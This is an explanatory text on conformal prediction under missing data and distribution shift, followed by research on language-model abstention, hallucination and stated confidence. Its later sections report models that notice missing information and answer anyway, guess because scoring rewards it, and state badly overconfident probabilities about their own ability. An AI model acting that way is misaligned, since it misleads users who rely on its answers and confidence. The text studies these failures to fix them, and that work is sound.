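If the 90th smallest error is three days and the model predicts seven days for a new patient, the range is four to ten days. For $n$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$th smallest score, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in this form and shows that developers sometimes don't need all $n$ outcomes to find the cut-off. A 90% target needs at least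 nine calibration cases. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the rule gives an infinite range.

The guarantee requires that the calibration cases and the new case be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, as are cards from a shuffled deck. If the new patient's error score is added to the other 99 and there are no ties, exchangeability makes it equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score is at or below the cut-off exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. The argument does not require the model to be accurate or its errors to follow a bell curve, but a poor model has large errors and therefore produces wide ranges.

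The 90% is an average over all patients and all the sets of 99 calibration cases the hospital might have drawn. For a single set, the share of future patients whom the ranges cover differs from 90% by about 2.4 percentage points on average, and a little under half of all sets give less than 90%. A hospital that wants more assurance can raise the cut-off to, for example, the 95th smallest score, and about 97% of calibration sets would then give at least 90% coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) develops guarantees of this stricter kind for populations that have changed.

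The guarantee also doesn't mean that a particular patient has a 90% chance of leaving between day four and day ten. Stays after a routine operation may vary by a day and stays after a stroke by weeks, yet the simple method gives both patients a range six days wide. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the target for every possible combination of feature values and still give ranges narrow enough to be useful.

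A widely used refinement, *conformalized quantile regression*, lets the width of the range vary between patients. The model predicts a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. The error score is the distance from the true value to the nearer limit, counted as negative if the value lies between the limits. If the limits are five and nine days, a stay of ten days scores 1 and a stay of six days scores −1. The cut-off then moves both limits by the same amount for every patient. The guarantee is the same as before and still holds only on average.

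### Coverage for each missingness pattern

An average of 90% can hide a group for which the ranges usually fail. Suppose that 90% of patients have full records and 95% coverage, and that the other 10% have gaps in their records and 45% coverage. The total is still

$$0.90 \times 95\% + 0.10 \times 45\% = 90\%.$$

Zaffran and colleagues proved that filling in missing values by almost any standard method leaves the overall guarantee intact, for values missing at random or not, because cases that were exchangeable before remain so afterwards. But they also showed why coverage differs between patterns. Take an outcome that is a weighted sum of bell-shaped features plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a feature with weight $\beta$ is missing, and its standard deviation given the recorded features is $s$, the narrowest possible 90% range has the width

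$$2 \times 1.645 \times \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \beta^2 s^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $s = 1$, the range should be 3.3 wide when the feature is present and 7.4 when it is missing. If a tenth of the records lack the feature and all ranges have the same width, one that gives 90% coverage overall, they cover about 93% of the complete records and 59% of the incomplete ones.

In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2026) filled in the missing values in simulated data with ten features, then applied split conformal prediction with a 90% target. Coverage was 90.6% overall but only 61.8% for the worst of the 1,024 patterns of missing values.

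A separate cut-off for every pattern of missing values would solve the problem, but with $2^d$ patterns, some will have too few calibration cases. Zaffran and colleagues instead hide values in the calibration data. Suppose a new patient has no oxygen reading. Their method *MDA-Exact* takes the calibration patients who have complete records or lack only the oxygen reading, hides that reading wherever it is present, and computes the cut-off from these patients. It discards a calibration patient who lacks a blood pressure reading. *MDA-Nested* keeps that patient and hides their oxygen reading as well. When it uses this calibration patient's error, it also hides the new patient's blood pressure, so that both predictions use the same readings. *MDA-Nested* can therefore use every calibration case, but its ranges tend to be too wide because it often predicts with less information than the new patient's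 record contains.

Both methods guarantee the target coverage for each pattern of missing values only if values are missing completely at random and knowing which ones are missing doesn't help predict the outcome once all the feature values are known. The proof for MDA-Nested also assumes that hiding more features never makes the outcome more predictable, and it applies to a slightly modified version of the method. In a test on 28,855 severely injured patients, the task was to predict the level of platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding. Ordinary conformal prediction had more than 90% coverage overall but less than 90% for patients with complete records, so the overall figure can hide low coverage even among patients with no missing values. MDA raised coverage for that group above 90%.

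Fan and colleagues extended the guarantee to every missingness mechanism. They fill in the calibration records with random plausible values, then hide the values missing from the new case, so every calibration case is usable. The resulting data still differ from real cases with the same values missing. The method corrects for this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common each calibration record would be among the real cases. It either weights the error scores by this ratio or keeps each case with a probability proportional to it, a version called *ARC*. The guarantee is exact only if the ratio is known, and in practice a classifier has to estimate it.

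On the ten-feature data, with half of all values missing completely at random, the new ranges were about 30% narrower than MDA-Nested's. On real concrete-strength data, they were 10% to 12% narrower. Most of the protection seems to come from hiding the same features rather than from the correction, because the worst pattern still had about 89% coverage without the correction. The advantage shrank with more features. The next table shows average results for 1,000 patterns on data with 100 features. The ideal widths are those achievable by someone who knew exactly how the data arose.

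| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Width for the easiest patterns | Width for the hardest patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90% | 17.7–20.4 | 24.3–26.7 |
| ARC | 91% | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Weighted | 88% | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| MDA-Nested | 93% | 29.6 | 30.9 |

MDA-Exact had too few usable calibration cases to give any finite ranges. The weighted version slightly missed the target. ARC met it, but its ranges were almost equally wide for every pattern, so those for the easiest patterns were at least a third wider than necessary.

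A tree-based method from November 2026 does without filling in values. Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, train an ensemble of decision trees that can process incomplete records directly. They describe each case by the outputs of the trees together with its missingness pattern, and use the calibration cases to learn a cut-off that varies with this description. The strength of the guarantee depends on what it covers:

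- For all the cases in which a given feature is missing, coverage is at least 90%, whatever the mechanism.
- For one complete pattern, coverage is at least 90% if the pattern occurs in the calibration data and the method gives it an adjustment of its own.
- For patterns that the calibration data may lack, the guarantee is only approximate. The possible shortfall depends on the number of calibration cases and on how well the trees' outputs and the markers for missing features can single out the pattern.

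The most realistic test used hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large database of intensive-care patients, to predict length of stay from 300 features. There were 1,000 calibration cases, and the 2,331 test cases had 50 missingness patterns. Coverage was 92.3% overall. Averaged over all patterns, the shortfall from the 90% target was 1.5 percentage points, counting zero for patterns that met it, and the average width was 114.8. Replacing the trees with filled-in values and keeping everything else the same gave almost the same width, 115.0, but the shortfall rose to 4.9 points and 27 of the 50 patterns missed the target. Patterns with less than 85% coverage under the tree-based method had appeared in the calibration data only 1.6 times on average. The tree-based method is also slow, taking about a second per prediction with six features, compared with five thousandths of a second for ARC.

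### When new cases differ from past ones

All of these guarantees depend on new cases coming from the same population as the calibration cases. Under distribution shift, they come from a different population, so a new case's error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. Calibrated probabilities fail for the same reason. If a recession raises the default rate from 5% to 20%, but missed payments remain as common as before among defaulters and among repayers, a borrower with a missed payment has a 50% chance of default. The payment-record forecaster still gives 17%. Its AUROC remains 0.65, so testing how well it ranks borrowers would not reveal the error.

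Weighting can repair covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome doesn't. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) describes the standard method, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each calibration case with features $x_i$ gets the weight

$$w(x_i) = \frac{\text{frequency of } x_i \text{ among new cases}}{\text{frequency of } x_i \text{ among calibration cases}},$$

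and the cut-off for a 90% target is the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 90%. Suppose 20 of 100 calibration patients are old, but half of the patients at a new hospital are. Each old patient then has a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and each young one $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, so an old patient's error counts four times as much. If the weights are correct, the average guarantee holds again.

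Weighting makes the cut-off less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer cases. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} = \frac{100^2}{156.25} = 64,$$

which means that the 100 patients are worth about as much as 64 unweighted ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that this is only a rough guide. In three simulated shifts with the same effective sample size, the variance of the coverage matched the usual formula in one, was 12% above it in another and 27% below it in the third. Coverage varies more than the formula predicts when the heavily weighted cases are also the ones with large errors.

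The new case's own weight counts towards the total, since its error is unknown and might be the largest. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, no finite range can reach a 90% target, so the method gives an infinite range, which amounts to abstaining. This happens when the calibration data contain hardly any similar cases. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is more dangerous, because the inputs still look familiar. The method then gives finite ranges without a valid guarantee, as it would in the recession example.

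*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested these limits on seven engineering datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. On new data from the original conditions, the conformal methods' ranges contained at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any in it or an air-quality sensor's first winter, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a finite range. No type of method was consistently better than the others. Ranges from models built from decision trees stayed the same width beyond the training data, because trees give constant predictions there. Ranges from Gaussian processes widen away from the data, but some reached full coverage only by growing to twice the span of all the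 outcomes in the dataset.

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, kept its coverage near the target on the cases it answered, but on average it abstained on 85% of cases from unfamiliar conditions. For old concrete, it covered only 67% of the few cases it answered. The researchers attribute the abstentions to small effective sample sizes rather than errors in the estimated weights, because the method abstained just as often with exact weights. Abstaining is reasonable when the calibration data contain no relevant cases, but it doesn't give an engineer the estimate they need for old concrete.

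Tests in other fields found similar losses:

- *SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the strength of steel with a 90% target. Coverage was 91.0% on randomly chosen test samples, 83.1% on new groups of steel grades, and 37.6% on samples from a data source that the developers had held out entirely. The average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals throughout, so the ranges gave almost no warning.
- *KMM-CP* (2026) studies molecules, with targets from 50% to 90%. On one dataset, BBB-Martins, the average gap between the target and the actual coverage grew from 3 percentage points on a random split to 46 on molecules with different structures. On another, AMES, it grew from 1 point to 8.

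Data shifts with the same cause can leave coverage almost unchanged in one task and greatly reduce it in another. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and tested them on the period after July 2020. The target coverage was 90%, and the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated with the size of the loss.

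How heavily a model relied on its single most important feature was a better predictor, and developers can measure this before they use the model. Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83, where 1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly. With only eight tasks, that is suggestive at best. One model lost almost no coverage even though a single feature accounted for 43% of its total feature importance. The correlation was also much weaker for random forests and neural networks.

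The direct way to detect a shortfall is to compare the ranges with outcomes as they arrive, as *SteelAgent* recommends. A steel mill can measure a new batch within days, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

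## How language models handle missing information and state their confidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Users can ask anything, so nobody can list in advance what a question should contain, and nothing marks a missing fact the way an empty field does in a loan file. The model has to work out from the wording whether a necessary fact is missing, and then answer, decline or ask for it.

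### Questions without a definite answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The question doesn't give the dog's weight, and the dose is 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog but 150 for a 30-kilogram dog. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of whether language models abstain from answering when they should. The test has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions fall into six groups, and the table gives a simple example of each.

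| Why there is no definite answer | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The situation lacks a needed detail | The dose for a dog of unknown weight | Asking for the weight |
| The intent is unclear | "Who is the prime minister?" | Asking which country |
| The question assumes something false | "Why did Einstein refuse the Nobel Prize?" | Correcting the mistake |
| The answer may have changed since training | "Who won last night's match?" | Looking it up |
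| The answer depends on the person | "Is it better to live in a city?" | Setting out the considerations |
| Nobody knows | "When will the next great earthquake hit Tokyo?" | Saying so |

The researchers count any response that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, including one that points out what is wrong with the question. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and used another language model to classify the responses. That model correctly classified about 88% of a sample that people had labelled by hand. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical diagnosis questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) abstained about equally often.

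Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the kinds of responses that receive a high reward become more common. In mathematics, the reward is usually for a correct final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions but abstained 24% less on average. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy further and generally made them abstain even less. A plausible cause is that training problems nearly always have a solution, so declining to answer brings no reward.

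### Mentioning the gap and answering anyway

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. The open and closed models they tested solved most complete problems but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those that lacked necessary information. The researchers then studied two open models closely: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which abstained on 18.6%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which abstained on 21.1%.

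For every 1,000 incomplete questions, the DeepSeek model mentioned the missing information in its reasoning on 453. It abstained on 186 of these and answered the other 267 anyway. It answered the remaining 547 without mentioning that anything was missing. Gu and colleagues call the 267 cases the detection-to-abstention gap. Fixing these cases only requires the model to act on what it has already written, whereas fixing the 547 requires it to get better at finding missing information.

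The *Judge-Then-Solve* method trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices. Nobody can work out how many slices are left without knowing how many there were at the start.

1. The researchers fine-tune the model on 1,091 example responses. Each one begins by listing what the question provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and gives a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable".
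2. The model then attempts complete and incomplete questions, eight times each. After the verdict "unanswerable" it must stop reasoning and explain what is missing. After "answerable" it must go on to solve the problem.
3. A response earns one point for following this format and one if its final answer agrees with its verdict. If it meets both conditions, it also earns a point for abstaining on an incomplete question or solving a complete one. It earns nothing for a wrong or unsupported answer, and loses a point for abstaining on a complete question.
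4. Failed responses gain or lose up to 0.1 points for their length. Shorter ones do better if the model should have abstained, and longer ones do better if the question was complete.

The scoring in step 3 determines how sure the model should be that a question is incomplete before it abstains. Suppose a question is incomplete with probability $q$, and the model would solve it with probability $p$ if it is complete. Answering then scores $(1-q)p$ on average, and abstaining scores $q-(1-q)$. With $p = 0.9$, abstaining scores higher only if $q$ is above about 66%. If the question is clearly complete but too hard for the model, a wrong guess scores zero and abstaining loses a point. The training therefore teaches a model to decline incomplete questions, but not questions beyond its ability.

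Gu and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. One only instructs the model to check for missing information first, and the other uses reinforcement learning without the required verdict. The table shows percentages of incomplete questions, except in the last column, which shows how often the model abstained when it mentioned the gap.

| Model | Method | Mentioned the gap | Abstained | Abstained after mentioning it |
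|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek | Instruction | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen | None | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen | Instruction | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 |

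Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the cases in which a model mentions a gap and answers anyway. It also made the DeepSeek model much better at finding gaps, but Qwen found no more gaps with it than with the plain instruction. Qwen still answered more than a quarter of the incomplete questions, nearly always because it had overlooked what was missing. The training questions were mostly mathematical, while the tests also covered history, science and medicine, so what the models learned carried over to other subjects. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

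The training also makes a model sometimes decline questions it could have answered. The DeepSeek model answered every complete question before training but only 92.4% afterwards. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how common incomplete questions are. If 50 of 1,000 questions are incomplete, the trained model justifiably declines about 35 more questions than before and needlessly declines about 72 more. If 500 are incomplete, it justifiably declines about 350 more and needlessly declines 38 more.

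In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first compared reasoning models with people. The 83 participants whose results they analysed took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. They typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but much of the rest was repeated attempts at a solution. People and models also made different mistakes. Someone asked "Who is the prime minister?" may name the one in their own country, while a model is more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a typical campus has, and calculate with it.

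Their remedy penalises reasoning that continues after the model has mentioned the gap. If a response has $n$ sentences of reasoning and the $k$th is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model mentions the gap in its tenth sentence. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92. If it writes 40 sentences before abstaining, it earns 0.63, and if it answers after 40, only 0.13.

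This training raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, according to the paper's results section (its abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention and reduced accuracy by only 2 points, so the main benefit of the extra term is shorter reasoning. A simple length penalty shortened the reasoning even more but reduced accuracy by 9 points.

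### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or from 2025 and earlier. More recent results are better on one task, SQuAD 2.0, where each question comes with a passage of text that may not contain the answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that leading commercial models, including a Claude and a Gemini model, answered only 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open models without special training answered 29% to 51%. In this task, the model has all the relevant evidence and only has to detect that the answer is missing.

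The task is harder when the model has only what it retains from training as evidence. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They asked eight models each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. A model that can tell the two versions apart should abstain much more often when the correct answer is missing.

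No model abstained much more often when the correct answer was removed. The average increase was 5 percentage points. The largest increases were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, and only these two were statistically significant. The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct answer was available. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra almost never did, the Gemini models did in about 6% of cases, the Claude models in 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra in 63%.

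An abstention is therefore weak evidence that the correct answer is missing from the options. If half of the questions include the correct answer, the probability that it is absent rises only from 50% to 54% when Astra abstains. Astra also had the best overall score, at 54.1% correct, but a program that always abstained would get 50%, since abstaining is the right response to every question without a correct option. The test is a little unfair to cautious models, though, because each question concerns a finding from a single paper that the models could not consult. A model that has never encountered the finding has good reason to abstain even when the correct answer is listed.

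### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations, and their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces them to both stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to produce text like its training data. Some facts, such as how to spell a word, follow a pattern, but birthdays don't, so a model can learn them only by encountering them. The paper shows that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones, and that a model's error rate when producing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying them. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about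 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 365 such questions, guessing earns about one point and produces about 364 false answers, while answering "I don't know" every time earns zero.

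Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly and can narrow each of the other 40 to four possible answers. Model A abstains on those 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of Model A | Score of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 of a point | 60 | 60 |
| 1 point | 60 | 40 |

As in selective prediction, the scoring determines how confident a model should be before it answers. With a penalty of $w$ points, answering beats abstaining only if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

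$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Developers train models to do well on well-known tests and compare them by their scores. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses, and that the main tests need new scoring rules. To penalize wrong answers, the test designer has to decide how bad an error is, which depends on the setting, since an error in a prescription can do far more harm than one in a pub quiz.

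Developers can also change the reward during training. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 30% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for "I don't know" and found that moderate ones substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

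### Asking for what is missing

A model that declines to calculate the dog's dose avoids an error, but the owner still doesn't know how much to give the dog. If the model asked for the dog's weight, it could calculate the dose. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the answer could improve the decision and how much money or effort it takes to get. In the earlier lending example, knowing the payment records raised the lender's profit on 1,000 borrowers from €45,000 to €55,500, so asking for the record is worthwhile if it costs less than €10.50 per applicant.

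Medical diagnosis works largely this way, because patients rarely mention everything relevant at the start. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

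These results show that an AI system can start from an incomplete description, gather more information and reach accurate conclusions. It is unclear how much of the system's advantage came from asking better questions and how much from interpreting the answers better. Researchers could separate the two by giving the system and the physicians identical information and comparing their diagnoses. A simulation can also leave out obstacles found in real cases, such as patients who misremember their symptoms or laboratories that take a week to return results.

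### How well models state their confidence

When nobody can supply a missing fact, a model can still answer and say how sure it is, most simply as a percentage. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to do this on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no model can have seen them in training. There are 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that are practically impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered all the questions three times.

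The researchers scored the stated percentages by the Brier score, where lower is better. With four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% is right a quarter of the time, and scores

$$0.25 \times (1-0.25)^2 + 0.75 \times (0-0.25)^2 = 0.1875.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

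A model's confidence can still be useful if its score is above 0.1875, because the random guesser is right much less often than these models. A more informative comparison is with someone who gives the model's answers but always states its average accuracy $a$ as their confidence, which gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. The last column of the table shows this score, calculated from the published accuracies.

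| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

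Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five models that did worse than random guessing, yet its percentages were more informative than its average accuracy alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages added no information overall, and Flash-Lite's were misleading. The two best models got the same score, but Gemini had more correct answers, while Opus was better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. The human volunteer was better at this than either model, though one person is too few to represent people in general.

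On the practically unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. In most uses, such underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. GPT-5 scored worse when it reasoned least (0.141) than at its standard (0.117) and high (0.121) settings. The test has only 200 questions, all multiple-choice and in English, so it may not predict how well a model judges a long answer or a medical opinion.

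### Good ranking and wrong probabilities

Models can be far more overconfident about work they have not yet done. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability on August 12, 2026, and worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded 13 problems from their main analysis because they had already been solved by August 12 or had faulty wording. The model settled nine of the other 87, with proofs that a computer program has checked.

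The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it succeeded in only 10.3% of cases. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time. Still, it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it settled. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a problem it settled had about a 71% chance of having received a higher probability than one it didn't.

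| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

A forecast can rank cases well and still be wrong as a probability. Dividing every stated probability by six doesn't change the order of the problems, so the AUROC is still 0.714, but the average probability becomes 10.3% and the Brier score falls from 0.351 to about 0.09. Someone choosing which problems to work on could have used the original numbers, because only their order matters for that. The 17 problems rated at 75% or more had a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 7.1% for the other 70. Someone deciding whether to promise a solution by September would have needed the corrected numbers. However, the factor of six comes from these outcomes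 and might be wrong for another field or a longer deadline.

The overconfidence often came from mistaking a promising approach for a proof. The model gave one problem a 90% chance and reduced it to a set of inequalities, but couldn't prove them.

Because the model chose the problems itself, the study does not show how it would have done on problems to which it gave less than 50%. It might be well calibrated or too pessimistic there, so the study does not measure its overconfidence about open problems in general. The selection may well have lowered the AUROC too, because a list that included obviously hopeless problems would be easier to rank. But selection does not explain the model's overconfidence about the problems it did choose. If a model is calibrated, its 60% predictions come true about 60% of the time, however it chose the problems.

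The AUROC is also imprecise because it is based on nine successes, several of which used related proofs. It could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. But the gap between 61.7% and 10.3% is much too large to be due to chance.

### Stated, sampled and internal confidence

Developers can measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a percentage, by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree, or by examining the model's internal activity while it works.

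In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, comparing each model's stated confidence with the agreement between its repeated answers. To measure agreement, they asked each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the original. To measure stated confidence, they showed each model its original answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. The figures are AUROCs, which measure how well each method separates correct answers from wrong ones.

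| Confidence signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Percentage stated when shown the answer | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement between repeated answers did worst, although it took three extra answers. It can expose an error only if the model answers differently on another attempt. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra answers, and Claude repeated two of its eight. The exact AUROCs are uncertain because there were so few errors, but these six are enough to show that agreement does not reliably indicate that an answer is correct.

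A language model's stated confidence depends on how someone asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answer fixed, the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. A hospital that sent every answer below 80% confidence to a doctor would therefore send a somewhat different set if it reworded the request. The researchers also found that errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. Automatic scoring had marked several correct answers wrong, and correcting those marks raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9%.

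Without special training, stated confidence tends to cluster at a few high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled mathematical answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. An obvious remedy is to reward honest percentages during reinforcement learning. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, a common reward is

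$$R = z - (c-z)^2.$$

A wrong answer reduces the reward by 0.81 points if the stated confidence is 90%, but by only 0.04 if it is 20%. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.

However, a model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. If it almost always states 90% or more, it rarely states 20% on a wrong answer and so rarely receives the higher reward for doing so. Wang and colleagues proved that the training signal for a given value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model uses it. In their experiment, this reward reduced average overconfidence but did not improve the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones during training. The trained model's confidence also adapted poorly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easy one, but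 its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their solution is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before training it with the reward above. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that are correct and its own correctness. If 20 of the 50 are correct, the correct answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average is still 40%. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns only the confidence from the wrong answers, not the reasoning. On mathematical tests, adding this step reduced the expected calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, which differ from the training problems, the calibration error fell from 0.312 to 0.182, but an average gap of 18 percentage points is still large for anyone relying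 on the stated confidence.

Researchers can also look for signs of missing information in a model's internal computations instead of its words. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable mathematics problems. The probes used the numbers that five open models compute internally while they reason. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were more than 80% accurate, which shows that the internal computations contained information about whether a problem was answerable. Yet for more than half of the unanswerable problems, most of the models still gave an answer or never reached a conclusion.

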